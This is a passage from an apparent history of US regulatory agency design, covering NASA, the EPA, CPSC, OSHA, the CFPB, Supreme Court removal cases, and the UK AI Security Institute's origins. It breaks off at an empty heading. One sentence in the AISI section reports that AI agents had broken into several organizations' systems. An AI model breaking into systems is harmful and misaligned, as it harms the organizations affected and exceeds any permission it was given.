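The agency has meanwhile lost many of the people who make such judgements. In July 2025 NASA said that nearly 3,900 of its roughly 18,000 civil servants had applied to leave under the Trump administration's resignation programmes. The same month, about 300 current and former employees, many of them anonymous, published a protest, the Voyager Declaration. They warned against weakening the system that lets engineers raise safety concerns outside a project's chain of command, which NASA had strengthened after Columbia. Early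 in 2026 the new administrator, Jared Isaacman, said he would bring contractors' work back into the civil service to rebuild NASA's engineering skills, much as the National Academy of Public Administration had recommended in 1991. But new recruits will find it harder to learn on the job if many experienced engineers have left.

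## The EPA and Ruckelshaus's early enforcement

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets and enforces limits on pollution in the United States. President Richard Nixon assembled it in 1970 from offices in several departments, and it has never had its own founding statute. Its first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, began threatening cities and companies with legal action within days, months before he decided how to organize the staff. Critics later said this start made the agency better at suing polluters than at deciding which pollution mattered most. But Congress was also setting much of the agency's agenda at the time.

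### Fifteen programmes and their laws

The Ash Council was a group of advisers reviewing the structure of government for Nixon. In April 1970, a week after the first Earth Day, it recommended a single independent agency to control pollution (Ash Council, 1970). Every existing department had a mission that might bias its judgement. The Interior Department, for example, might favour natural resources over farmers or city dwellers.

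Nixon sent Congress a reorganization plan in July. Either house could veto it within 60 days, but neither could amend it. Roy Ash, who had chaired the council, later stressed this advantage in *Reinstatement of Executive Reorganization Authority* (1974). Neither house objected, and the plan took effect on 2 December.

The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* provided for an administrator, a deputy and up to five assistant administrators. It transferred to them functions that other officials already held by law, and gave them no new powers over polluters. Responsibility for water pollution came from the Department of the Interior. Responsibility for air pollution, solid waste, drinking water and part of radiation control came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, along with the Food and Drug Administration's power to limit pesticide residues in food. Pesticide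 registration came from the Department of Agriculture, and some radiation standards came from the Atomic Energy Commission. According to EPA's retrospective, the transfers covered 15 programmes from five agencies, with 5,800 employees and a budget of $1.4 billion.

Each programme kept its own statute, so officials in the same agency worked under different rules. They also brought old quarrels with them, much as NASA had inherited the habits of older laboratories. Pesticide staff from the Department of Agriculture had often tried to thwart their counterparts in the health department, and both groups now reported to Ruckelshaus.

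The agency also inherited its congressional overseers. Ruckelshaus had to report to 15 committees, and he asked the leaders of both houses to merge them. The leaders sent him to the committee chairmen. In an interview for EPA's *William D. Ruckelshaus* (1993), he recalled that each chairman agreed to a merger as long as his own committee ended up in charge. By the 1980s, about 50 committees oversaw the agency.

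### The abandoned design

The Ash Council had warned against dividing the new agency into air, water and land offices. A factory that filters its smoke produces solid waste, which may pollute a river. Separate offices could each solve their own problem by shifting the pollution to another office's area. The council wanted the EPA to organize its staff by function instead, with divisions for monitoring, research, standards, enforcement and assistance.

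Alain Enthoven, an analyst who had worked on the organization of the Defense Department, urged Ruckelshaus to do this at once. Douglas Costle, a consultant who had worked for the Ash Council, liked the idea but thought the separate statutes made it impractical in the short term. Ruckelshaus adopted a three-stage compromise on Costle's advice, which Williams (1993) describes in *The Guardian*, a history published by the agency.

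In the first stage of the reorganisation, Ruckelshaus appointed assistant administrators for three functions: management, research, and a combination of standards, enforcement and legal advice. The five inherited programmes continued alongside them. In April 1971 he grouped these programmes under two more assistant administrators, one for air and water and the other for pesticides, radiation and solid waste. He never carried out the last stage, which would have abolished the programme offices. According to Williams, neither Ruckelshaus nor his successors had the time, the resources or much inclination to do so during the fight over enforcement.

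The laws probably mattered more than the distraction. An office that administered the Clean Air Act had its own deadlines, supporters and congressional committee. Schroeder (1991), in *Foreword*, summarizes research by the management scholar Alfred Marcus, who traced how early plans to organize the agency by function gave way to a structure based on type of pollution. The EPA was still organized that way twenty years later.

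### Why Ruckelshaus started with enforcement

Ruckelshaus was a 38-year-old Justice Department lawyer who did not think of himself as an environmentalist. In the early 1960s he had worked for Indiana's attorney general, driving around the state with a sanitary engineer, Jerry Hansler, to collect samples from streams full of dead fish. When they pushed a large company, it threatened to move south, and the governor's office called to ask what they were doing. Ruckelshaus concluded that states competing for factories could not control pollution, but that a federal agency could, because companies could not avoid its rules by moving to another state.

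Ruckelshaus's experience in Indiana made enforcement seem natural, but he also had a political reason for it. He told the EPA interviewer that the public had demanded action and he needed to show that the government could respond. He wanted goals that the EPA could achieve without running out of work, and two other agencies served as warnings. NASA had reached the Moon and then seemed unsure what to do next, while the Office of Economic Opportunity had set out to reduce poverty and could never point to enough progress.

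Suing large polluters suited the new agency because the results were visible and the defendants were unpopular. Many executives publicly dismissed environmentalism as a fad. In the EPA Alumni Association's *Interview with Bill Ruckelshaus and his former assistants* (2013), Ruckelshaus called the situation "almost ideal" for a new agency, with "a handy villain" ready to confront the government. Commerce Secretary Maurice Stans had set up a council of industrialists to encourage voluntary promises, but Ruckelshaus doubted these would work, because a paper mill that paid for cleaner water would lose business to any competitor that did not.

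Ruckelshaus recruited with this work in mind. He had permission to hire 2,000 people, and tens of thousands applied in the first few months. He and the White House personnel chief, Fred Malek, agreed that each could veto the other's candidates for senior posts. The lawyers had a strong position from the start because the same assistant administrator ran enforcement, supervised the setting of standards and served as the agency's general counsel. To give the rest of the staff a sense of common purpose, Ruckelshaus held a nationwide meeting by closed-circuit film, where employees could question him and his deputies.

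### Cities, steel and DDT

A week after taking office, Ruckelshaus told a meeting of mayors in Atlanta that the EPA was giving Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit 180 days to stop violating water quality standards. All three were discharging badly treated sewage, and like many cities they had been waiting for federal money to build better plants. Cleveland's mayor, Carl Stokes, accused him of attacking cities run by Democrats. More than forty years later, Ruckelshaus told the EPA Alumni Association that he had been "a little more aggressive than I needed to be", but that he thought the announcement had shown that the government was serious.

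Ruckelshaus's legal powers were weak at first. The EPA could not yet set detailed limits on what a factory discharged, and its water law covered only waters that crossed state lines. Its lawyers therefore revived an 1899 act, originally meant to protect navigation, that banned dumping refuse into rivers and harbours without a permit. In its first year the EPA referred 152 cases to the Justice Department, most of them about water. Ruckelshaus recalled in a PBS interview that the agency took on U.S. Steel and Dow Chemical.

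The case against Armco Steel tested whether Ruckelshaus could resist the White House. In September 1971 a federal judge found that the company was releasing more than half a ton of toxic chemicals a day into the Houston Ship Channel, and ordered it to stop. Armco's president complained to Nixon that 300 workers would lose their jobs. A presidential aide pressed John Quarles, EPA's enforcement chief, to accept a 60-day delay. With another White House aide listening, Quarles called his regional staff, who told him that Armco had planned the layoffs before the ruling. The *Washington Star* then revealed that company officials had given money to Nixon's campaign. Armco agreed to install treatment equipment that met EPA's guidelines. Quarles and his staff had held firm, but the newspaper story made it much easier for them to win.

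The inherited staff had more influence over the decision on DDT, an insecticide that accumulates in wildlife. In January 1971 a court ordered Ruckelshaus to begin cancelling DDT's registration and to consider an immediate suspension. After 60 days he declined to suspend it. Many environmentalists suspected pressure from Jamie Whitten, the Mississippi congressman who controlled the agency's budget. Williams instead attributes the decision to the insect specialists from the Department of Agriculture, who gave Ruckelshaus the same reassuring advice they had given their old department.

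The agency then held months of hearings, and its hearing examiner recommended in April 1972 that farmers be allowed to keep using DDT. Ruckelshaus overruled him in June and banned nearly all uses, citing DDT's persistence in the environment and evidence that it might cause cancer in people. The episode is good evidence that a first leader can override inherited staff, though Ruckelshaus needed eighteen months, a court order and strong public support.

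### What Congress decided for him

Ruckelshaus could choose which polluters to sue, but he had to regulate air pollution. The Clean Air Act that Nixon signed on 31 December 1970 gave EPA about 90 days to issue national air quality standards. According to Ruckelshaus, officials handed him the finished standards three or four days before the deadline, with a six-foot pile of supporting documents, and assured him that everyone had agreed. He made a few changes and announced the standards. Industry leaders protested to the White House, which then set up a committee to review the agency's rules.

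The act also required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90 per cent within about five years, although they did not yet have the technology. Ruckelshaus refused their request for more time in 1972. A court made him reconsider, and he granted a year's extension in 1973, but the industry adopted the catalytic converter and cut emissions substantially. Congress took this as proof that deadlines worked and put deadlines into other laws. Ruckelshaus thought this was the wrong lesson, because a few car companies could redesign their products far more easily than thousands of farms and sewage plants could change their methods. The political scientist Terry Moe later interpreted such detailed environmental laws as an example of structural choice.

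The deadlines also forced the EPA to confront pollution from ordinary commuters, which its enforcement work had not prepared it to do. To meet the standards in Los Angeles, officials proposed petrol limits and a charge that would reach $450 a year on each of more than 90,000 parking spaces. Business leaders, unions and local politicians objected, and the agency backed down over parking.

### Did the lawsuits come at too high a price?

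Marcus and the political scientists Marc Landy, Marc Roberts and Stephen Thomas criticized this emphasis on enforcement. They thought Ruckelshaus's strategy favored lawyers and quick results over research, cooperation and careful thought about which risks to reduce first. In their 1990 book on EPA, *Asking the Wrong Questions*, Landy, Roberts and Thomas argued that the agency should have helped the public understand that cleaner air and water had costs and that the agency could not remove every risk.

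Ruckelshaus's recollections support part of this criticism. Within three months, he said, he had begun to doubt that anyone knew which pollutants were harmful, at what levels, or how much it would cost to control them. He called early relations with the states "terrible" because state officials felt that the EPA was pushing them around and ignoring what they had already done. When he returned to the agency in 1983, he made formal risk assessment central to its decisions, and he came to see the administrator as more of an educator than an advocate.

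Ruckelshaus defended his approach by arguing that the agency first had to convince people it would act. Research on pollutants would have taken years, and the air standards were due in months. Companies had already ignored agreements with the states because they did not expect anyone to enforce them. If the EPA had been cautious in its first year, it might well have lost the public support that protected it from the White House. Environmental groups would also have sued to enforce the deadlines, as they did anyway.

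The critics have a stronger case about the years that followed. Once Ruckelshaus had established the agency's credibility, he could have moved people and money towards research and common priorities, but he left in April 1973 without completing the reorganization meant to encourage this. Still, he probably could not have overcome the separate statutes, which a less combative founder would also have faced. The legal scholar Richard Lazarus, whose work Schroeder also summarizes, blames a cycle in which Congress set goals that EPA could not meet, then distrusted it for failing.

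### Gorsuch, 1981 to 1983

Ruckelshaus's immediate successors broadly shared his aims, so Anne Gorsuch, President Ronald Reagan's first EPA administrator, provides a better test of his influence. Gorsuch, a lawyer and former Colorado legislator, took over in May 1981 and wanted fewer regulations and a smaller agency. She soon abolished the separate enforcement office and divided its work among other parts of the agency. The EPA wrote in its own journal that the reorganization would better coordinate policy and legal efforts and increase efficiency (EPA, 1981).

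A new head could quickly reverse the emphasis on enforcement for which the agency was best known. Its operating budget fell by roughly a fifth in two years, and its workforce shrank from about 13,000 in 1980 to 10,800 in 1983. The number of civil cases it referred to the Justice Department fell from 210 in fiscal year 1980 to 112 in 1982.

Before Gorsuch took office, Ruckelshaus spent about six weeks trying to reach her, and offered help from all the former administrators. She thanked him and did not call for eight or nine months. In one office, her appointees kept coloured charts of career staff they considered disloyal and wanted to dismiss. They locked the charts away each night, but the staff knew about them.

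Employees resisted partly by leaking documents to reporters and Congress, while former officials publicized the budget cuts. In December 1982 the House held Gorsuch in contempt for withholding, on Reagan's orders, documents about the clean-up of toxic waste sites. She resigned in March 1983. A 1988 study by the political scientist B. Dan Wood found that enforcement of the clean air law had not simply followed the administration's wishes. He concluded that officials with enough resources and commitment could move enforcement in the opposite direction for a time.

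Reagan's chief of staff asked Ruckelshaus to return to the EPA. He accepted on the condition that he could choose his own senior team, since all but one or two of the 13 presidential appointees had lost their jobs. The Senate confirmed the replacements within three months without a dissenting vote. Referrals to the Justice Department rose to 251 in 1984, more than before Gorsuch arrived.

This recovery suggests that much of the founding generation's commitment had survived. When Ruckelshaus spoke to staff in the regions, he asked who had worked at EPA from the beginning, and sometimes as many as two-thirds of the audience stood. But this count left out the people who had resigned, and the old enthusiasm had faded. Staff who had talked about saving the environment in 1971 now asked him about pensions and employee rights. The regional offices had lost much of their early freedom to act quickly.

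The staff can't take all the credit either. Democrats controlled the House and investigated Gorsuch for months, and Ruckelshaus thought Reagan had invited him back because of public outrage. Public outrage had also led Nixon to create the agency. Congress responded to the scandal with even tighter laws, which left Gorsuch's successors with less discretion to reduce regulation, as she had set out to do. A 1984 act on hazardous waste, for example, imposed bans automatically if EPA missed its deadlines.

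### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has gone further than Gorsuch did, with less resistance from Congress. Administrator Lee Zeldin announced 31 deregulatory actions on one day in March 2025. That July the agency said its workforce would fall from 16,155 to 12,448, a cut of 23 per cent. It also suspended about 140 employees who signed a public letter of dissent.

In the same announcement, EPA said it would close its Office of Research and Development, which had about 1,500 staff, and create a smaller science office. It said the wider reorganization would move scientific expertise into the programme offices, such as those for air and water. The research office descended from one of the three functional divisions that Ruckelshaus set up in 1970, so closing it removed part of what remained of the Ash Council's design. It also put scientists closer to the officials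 who write regulations. This may make their work more useful to those officials, but it makes it harder for scientists to study problems that cross programmes or to reach conclusions that a programme's managers dislike.

The administration has also reorganized the air, enforcement and land offices. An agency spokesperson told E&E News that the changes would "better advance the agency's core mission" (*EPA advances restructuring, moves Energy Star program*). The 1970 plan let administrators assign duties to whichever officials they chose, so Zeldin did not need a new law to rearrange most of what Ruckelshaus had built.

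EPA enforcement has fallen sharply. The Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group founded by former EPA enforcement lawyers, counted 16 civil lawsuits that the Justice Department filed for the agency in the first year of Trump's second term, compared with 86 in the first year of his first term and 67 in President Joe Biden's first year. Lawsuits take a long time to prepare, so a year's total partly reflects earlier decisions. But the two earlier totals also included cases inherited from a predecessor, and both were far higher.

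The most important change concerns the Clean Air Act. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the act covered greenhouse gases, and in 2009 the EPA found that six of them endangered public health and welfare. This endangerment finding was the legal basis for limits on emissions from cars and supported later rules for power plants. In February 2026 the agency revoked the finding and all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It claimed this would save more than $1.3 trillion, a figure that excluded the damage from additional warming.

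States, health organizations and environmental groups sued. The government mainly argued that Congress had never authorized the EPA to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. If the courts accept this argument, a future administrator would need a new law from Congress to restore the limits.

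## Statutes written to constrain or shield an agency: the CPSC, OSHA and the CFPB

Congress could veto the plan that created the EPA but could not amend it, so industry had little chance to change the new agency's structure. The 1970 law behind the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the 1972 law behind the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) went through the ordinary legislative process, where business groups won provisions that slowed both agencies down. Some of the provisions that unions and consumer groups demanded also caused problems. In 2010, supporters of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave it stronger protection from later politicians. The Supreme Court struck down one of the bureau's two main safeguards in 2020 and upheld the other in 2024.

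### Moe on structural choice

Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that effectiveness rarely decides how an American agency is designed. A group that wants safer factories needs votes from legislators who answer to factory owners, and these legislators ask for changes to the agency's structure in return. They may want to divide its authority among several bodies, lengthen its procedures, or let companies appeal to the courts at every stage. In Moe's account, opponents want the agency to work badly, and compromise gives them part of what they want.

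Supporters also limit the agency's discretion by writing detailed duties, deadlines and fixed terms of office into the law, because their opponents may win the next election and inherit any discretion the agency has. These rules limit friendly agency heads as much as hostile ones. Presidents, a third group with its own interests, prefer agencies inside departments they control, because they will get the blame for failures.

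In later work, Moe expected less of this behaviour in Britain, where a new governing majority can usually rewrite its predecessor's laws. Formal protections are therefore less useful there, so politicians have less reason to accept a clumsy design to get them.

### The CPSC and its outside drafters

In 1970 a national commission estimated that household products injured 20 million Americans a year and killed 30,000. Consumer groups wanted an independent regulator, while President Richard Nixon and most business groups wanted to give the work to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The 1972 act made the CPSC an independent agency. Its five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The act also let anyone petition for a safety rule and required the commission to answer within 120 days.

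Manufacturers already wrote voluntary standards through trade associations and private testing bodies, and they wanted to keep that role. The act therefore required the commission, before drafting a rule itself, to invite outsiders to write one, choose among their offers and normally allow 150 days for the work. Consumer groups could accept this partly because they could make offers too. Business also won a clause requiring the commission to warn a company before publishing information that identified its product. Courts could strike down any safety rule that lacked "substantial evidence", a stricter test than most agencies faced for similar rules.

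In its first five years the commission completed only three mandatory standards under the act. The pool industry's trade association petitioned for the first, which covered swimming pool slides, and then drafted it. In 1978 an appeals court struck down the parts on warning signs and ladder chains because the commission had too little evidence that they would prevent injuries. Consumers Union, a product-testing group, began drafting a standard for lawnmowers in 1974, and the commission did not issue the final version until 1979.

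The petition right fits Moe's argument about supporters well. Consumer groups wanted it to keep an unfriendly commission from ignoring dangerous products, but it let outsiders, including manufacturers, choose much of a friendly commission's early work. The first chairman, Richard Simpson, used his independence to resist White House influence over staff appointments and to open meetings with companies to the public, but he had much less control over how fast the commission could write a rule.

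Congress abolished the outside drafting and the petition right in 1981. It also told the commission to rely on voluntary standards wherever they would adequately reduce the risk and most companies would follow them. The commission still issued few mandatory standards after 1981, so the 1972 procedure was only one cause of its low output.

### OSHA's divided authority

Unions wanted the Department of Labor, where they had influence, to write safety rules, inspect workplaces and punish employers. Nixon and the main business groups wanted an independent board to write the rules. The compromise gave rule-making and inspection to OSHA, a new agency inside the department, but sent employers' appeals to a separate three-member Review Commission. Senator Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, proposed the separate appeals body to save the bill. Research went to a new institute in the Department of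 Health, Education, and Welfare, which already employed specialists in workplace disease.

Each division caused problems. The research institute recommended dozens of limits on dangerous substances, but OSHA had its own priorities and turned few of these limits into rules. An employer who contests a citation in good faith does not normally have to fix the hazard until the case ends, so an appeal can delay safety improvements as well as fines. The Review Commission lost its quorum in April 2023 and could not decide appeals for more than two years.

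The unions won several provisions that limited OSHA's discretion. Workers could request an inspection and accompany the inspector, and inspectors had to cite serious violations even on a first visit. OSHA could also adopt existing industry standards without the usual procedure during its first two years. George Guenther, its first head, adopted about 4,400 of them in May 1971, a month after the act took effect. Industry bodies had written many of these as advice, and some covered details such as the shape of toilet seats. As binding rules, they made the agency look ridiculous to small businesses, and OSHA revoked more than 900 of them in 1978.

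Guenther could have taken most of the two years to sort the useful standards from the trivial ones. So even in an agency with a heavily negotiated statute, the first leader's choice damaged the agency's reputation for years. He also wasn't independent of the White House. In a 1972 memo, he proposed avoiding controversial new standards during Nixon's re-election campaign.

Congress's audit office later found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to complete each of 58 major standards between 1981 and 2010. The act's demanding test for evidence contributed to the delay, but much of it came from requirements added after the act was negotiated in 1970. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that OSHA must show a significant risk before limiting a toxic substance, and several presidents added economic reviews.

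### Procedures as political control

Moe treated cumbersome procedures mainly as harmful. In articles from 1987 and 1989 that founded a rival approach, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast saw them as a way for politicians to keep an agency close to the bargain behind its statute. Legislators cannot watch every decision, and punishing an agency afterwards takes time and votes. Procedures set in advance can partly replace both.

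Suppose policy lies on a line where 0 means no regulation and higher numbers mean stricter rules. The two houses of Congress and the president must all agree to any new law. Their preferred policies are 3, 5 and 7, and each favors policies closer to its own number. There is no regulation yet, and they agree on a statute meant to set policy at 4. All three gain, since policy is now 1 point away from the player at 3 instead of 3 points away, and it is also closer to the other two.

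The agency that carries out the law prefers 8. If it chose 8, all three players would prefer 7, so they could agree on a law to move policy back. If it chooses 7, the players at 3 and 5 object, but the player at 7 has what it wants and blocks any new law. The agency can therefore move policy from 4 to 7 without being overruled. The player at 3 is now 4 points from its ideal, which is worse for that player than having no regulation. If that player had expected this, it would have rejected the statute.

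To win that player's vote, the others can offer procedures, such as requiring the agency to publish a draft rule and invite comments before the rule takes effect. The player at 3 then learns of the plan while policy is still at 0. If that player is a house of Congress, it can refuse to pass a budget that pays for the rule. The threat is believable because the player prefers 0 to 7. But the player would accept anything milder than 6, so the agency has to come down to just under 6. A burden of proof can bring the policy closer to 4. If judges strike down any rule without good evidence, and the evidence supports nothing stricter than 4.5, the agency has to stop at 4.5, even though the player at 7 would have protected a stricter rule.

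Who bears the burden of proof makes a large practical difference. A company has to show the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective, whereas under a 1976 law the EPA had to show that an industrial chemical posed an unreasonable risk before banning it. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but an appeals court struck down most of it in 1991.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast also argued that legislators can use procedures to favour particular groups, a practice they called "stacking the deck". The political scientist Steven Balla tested this in 1998 using doctors' comments on a new Medicare fee schedule. He found that the comment process had not favoured the doctors the reform was meant to help. His study covers only one rule, but it shows that a procedure open to everyone may help whoever is best prepared to use it.

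### Commitment, and how much designers foresee

Murray Horn, a New Zealand Treasury official, put more weight on future legislators in *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995). In his account, legislators offer policies to groups in return for support, and groups give more support for a policy they expect to last. A promise of strict product safety is worth little if the next Congress can quietly undo it. Legislators can make the promise more credible by handing decisions to an independent commission or to the courts, but they then lose control over the agency themselves.

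Horn and the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle had described this choice in a 1989 reply to McCubbins, Noll and Weingast. Rules that keep an agency responsive to Congress protect the original bargain from officials, but they expose it to whoever controls Congress later. Rules that make the agency independent do the opposite. Designers therefore have to decide whether the agency or a later Congress is the greater threat to the bargain.

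All these theories assume that designers can predict roughly how a structure will work. The political scientist Paul Pierson challenged this in *The Limits of Design* (2000), arguing that politicians often think short-term, copy familiar models and fail to anticipate how a new institution will work. The CPSC and OSHA support him in part. Consumer groups do not seem to have expected manufacturers to use the petition right so effectively, and the unions surely did not want a rule about toilet seats. But business groups asked for more hearings, more evidence and more chances to appeal, and these slowed the agencies as one would expect. It seems easier to predict that an obstacle will slow an agency than that a safeguard will protect it.

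### The design of the CFPB

In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard professor of bankruptcy law, proposed a "Financial Product Safety Commission" modelled on the CPSC. She pointed out that nobody could sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of catching fire, but that lenders were selling mortgages with about the same chance of putting a family out of its home. After the financial crisis, Congress created the CFPB in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. It gave the bureau a single director rather than a board like the CPSC's. The director served a five-year term, and the president could remove him or her only for cause. Congress also let the bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, so the bureau would not have to ask Congress for a budget every year.

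Opponents also won concessions. Car dealers received an exemption for most of their lending, and banks with assets of $10 billion or less kept their existing examiners. A council of financial regulators could overturn a CFPB rule by a two-thirds vote, a check that no other banking regulator faced. The statute fits Moe's theory closely, though its supporters had enough votes to keep rule-making, inspection and enforcement in one agency.

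President Barack Obama put Warren in charge of setting up the bureau in September 2010. He made her an adviser to himself and the Treasury, a role that did not require a Senate vote. In just under a year she hired the first managers, set up a system for consumer complaints and began redesigning mortgage disclosure forms. She recruited Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio, to run enforcement, and Rohit Chopra to handle student loans. Both later became directors. Wilson expected founders to have this kind of influence through recruitment, but Cordray and Chopra got the job because Democratic presidents appointed them.

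Republicans tried to change the CFPB's design before it had a director. In May 2011, 44 senators said they would not confirm anyone to the post until Congress replaced it with a board and took control of the bureau's budget. Obama appointed Cordray in January 2012 without Senate approval, and the Senate confirmed him in July 2013. After Cordray resigned in 2017, President Donald Trump's acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested no money from the Federal Reserve for one quarter and ran the bureau on its reserves. He could do this because the funding rule let the head of the bureau, rather than Congress, decide how much to request.

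### The Supreme Court on the director and the money

A law firm that the CFPB was investigating challenged the director's protection from dismissal. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress could not give so much power to a single official whom the president could not remove at will. The justices left the rest of the statute in place. Trump's director, Kathy Kraninger, had a term that ran until late 2023, so the statute would have let her stay for nearly three years of Joe Biden's presidency. After the ruling, she resigned at Biden's request on his first day in office. Trump dismissed Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, early in 2025.

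Payday lenders challenged the bureau's funding in court. An appeals court agreed with them in 2022 that Congress had to approve the bureau's budget more directly, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling 7–2 in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a law satisfies the Constitution's rule on appropriations if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes officials may spend it on. Congress could still change the amount, and in July 2025 it cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5 per cent.

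### The fight over closure, 2025 and 2026

Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, became acting head of the CFPB in February 2025 and tried to close most of it. ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026) reports that he planned to cut the staff by 90 per cent. The employees' union sued, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the layoffs. In March 2026 he submitted a plan for smaller cuts, from 1,174 employees to 556. The appeals court sent the case back to Jackson in June and refused to let the cuts begin in the meantime. Cai's *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans* (2026) adds that the bureau had already announced it would move all staff to Washington, which was likely to make some resign.

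In November 2025 the bureau also said it would stop asking the Federal Reserve for money. The Justice Department had concluded that the "combined earnings" Congress let the bureau draw on meant the Federal Reserve's profits, and the Federal Reserve was losing money. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Signs of life at comatose consumer watchdog agency*, Jackson ruled that the administration was using this theory to get around her order. Asianet Newsable's *US CFPB Asks $145M From Fed To Carry Out Its Authorities* (2026) reports that the bureau then requested $145 million in January. In September a federal court in Oregon rejected the theory. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) reports that it was the third court to do so and the first to find that the refusal to request funds violated the Constitution as well as administrative law.

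The founding statute has so far kept the bureau open, because judges could point to duties and funding set by Congress, but it has not kept the bureau active. National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026) records one new public enforcement action in the year to June 2026. In the same period the bureau ended 16 orders against companies early and closed about 40 per cent of its pending investigations. It had previously brought about 30 public cases a year, according to a *Guardian* report summarized in UA.News' *US senators vow to restore consumer protection*. The bureau's current leaders argue that their predecessors exceeded the law and raised costs for consumers.

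Vought told Congress in July that a gentler approach was working, citing the credit card company Bilt as an example. The bureau had contacted Bilt after a badly managed transition, and Vought said the company was then able to fix its problems. Salon's *The Trump administration's plan for protecting consumers* (2026) reports that two weeks after his testimony, Bilt's customers received mistaken debt collection notices and their credit scores fell. Current and former officials said the bureau's old inspections could have caught the fault. One company's failure cannot show how well the approach works, and the officials who criticized it may already have disliked it.

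The next director may decide how large the bureau will be. Trump has nominated Brian Johnson, a bank executive who once worked there, and the union and the bureau agreed in July to pause the layoff case until the Senate acts. Jackson's injunction stays in force during the pause, according to Mondaq's *CFPB And NTEU Jointly Seek, And Obtain, Stay Of Litigation* (2026). If the Senate has confirmed nobody by 3 January 2027, both sides must tell her the next day whether the case should resume. Vought reached the legal limit on acting service in August, and his deputy, Mark Paoletta, took over. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but in *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), Ballard Spahr, a law firm that represents banks, does not expect the bureau to recover before a new president could take office in January 2029. The firm expects state attorneys general and private lawyers to bring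 more of the cases in the meantime.

### Trump v. Slaughter

*Seila Law* left in place a 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, that let Congress protect the members of commissions from dismissal. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, including Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming that they had done anything wrong. In May he removed the three Democrats on the CPSC, and the Supreme Court let their dismissals take effect while the litigation continued. His administration proposed moving the CPSC's work into the health department, much as Nixon had wanted in 1972.

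In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss those who use it on his behalf. He counted the Federal Trade Commission's work of writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power. He also questioned whether insulating officials from the president achieves its purpose, since they often become more subservient to Congress.

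Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, going back to the Interstate Commerce Commission. She and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given commissions such broad powers without protecting their members. In the earlier example, the player at 3 might have refused to vote for the statute. Gorsuch added that Congress may now need a veto-proof majority to take the powers back, because a president is unlikely to sign a bill removing authority he has just gained.

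The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, upholding protection for its governors because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) calls the ruling narrow, saying the administration lost because it had not let Lisa Cook argue her case before dismissing her. The Court did not settle how far Congress can protect judges of specialist tribunals such as the Tax Court, or lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency head, from removal.

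Congress can still make an agency harder to control without protecting anyone's job. It can require a quorum, or a majority large enough to need votes from both parties, before the agency acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. They would constrain a president who wants to use the agency, but help one who wants it to do nothing.

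Protection for lower officials has survived one court challenge so far. After an earlier dispute over political interference, Congress required an advisory board to approve the removal of the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. In 2025 the administration tried to remove the director, Michael Abramowitz, without that approval. *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit* (2026), in the conservative outlet RedState, reports that an appeals court upheld his protection on 10 November. The judges reasoned that the president keeps enough control because he can dismiss the board's members. Trump had already dismissed six of the seven and left their seats empty, so he may need the Senate to confirm new members before the board can approve Abramowitz's removal.

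## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models, often before companies release them, and advises the British government on their risks. Ministers created it in 2023 without a statute, so it has none of the legal powers that Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and companies let it test their models voluntarily. By late 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organizations' systems, members of Parliament were arguing over whether Britain needed an AI regulator as well.

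### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on advanced AI and gave it an initial £100 million. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just warned in the *Financial Times* against a race to build "God-like AI". On 2 November, the last day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce's research team into the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

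Ministers set out the institute's mandate in a policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to test advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and share information among governments, companies, researchers and the public. The institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

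The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate, a division of a government department with no separate legal existence. A minister can rename, move or close it without asking Parliament, much as a US Secretary of Labor could abolish the department's Administrative Review Board. In the 2023 paper, the government promised to keep the institute's annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, but only if the institute could show that it still needed the money. AISI has since said its budget is £66 million a year.

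### Hiring from the AI companies

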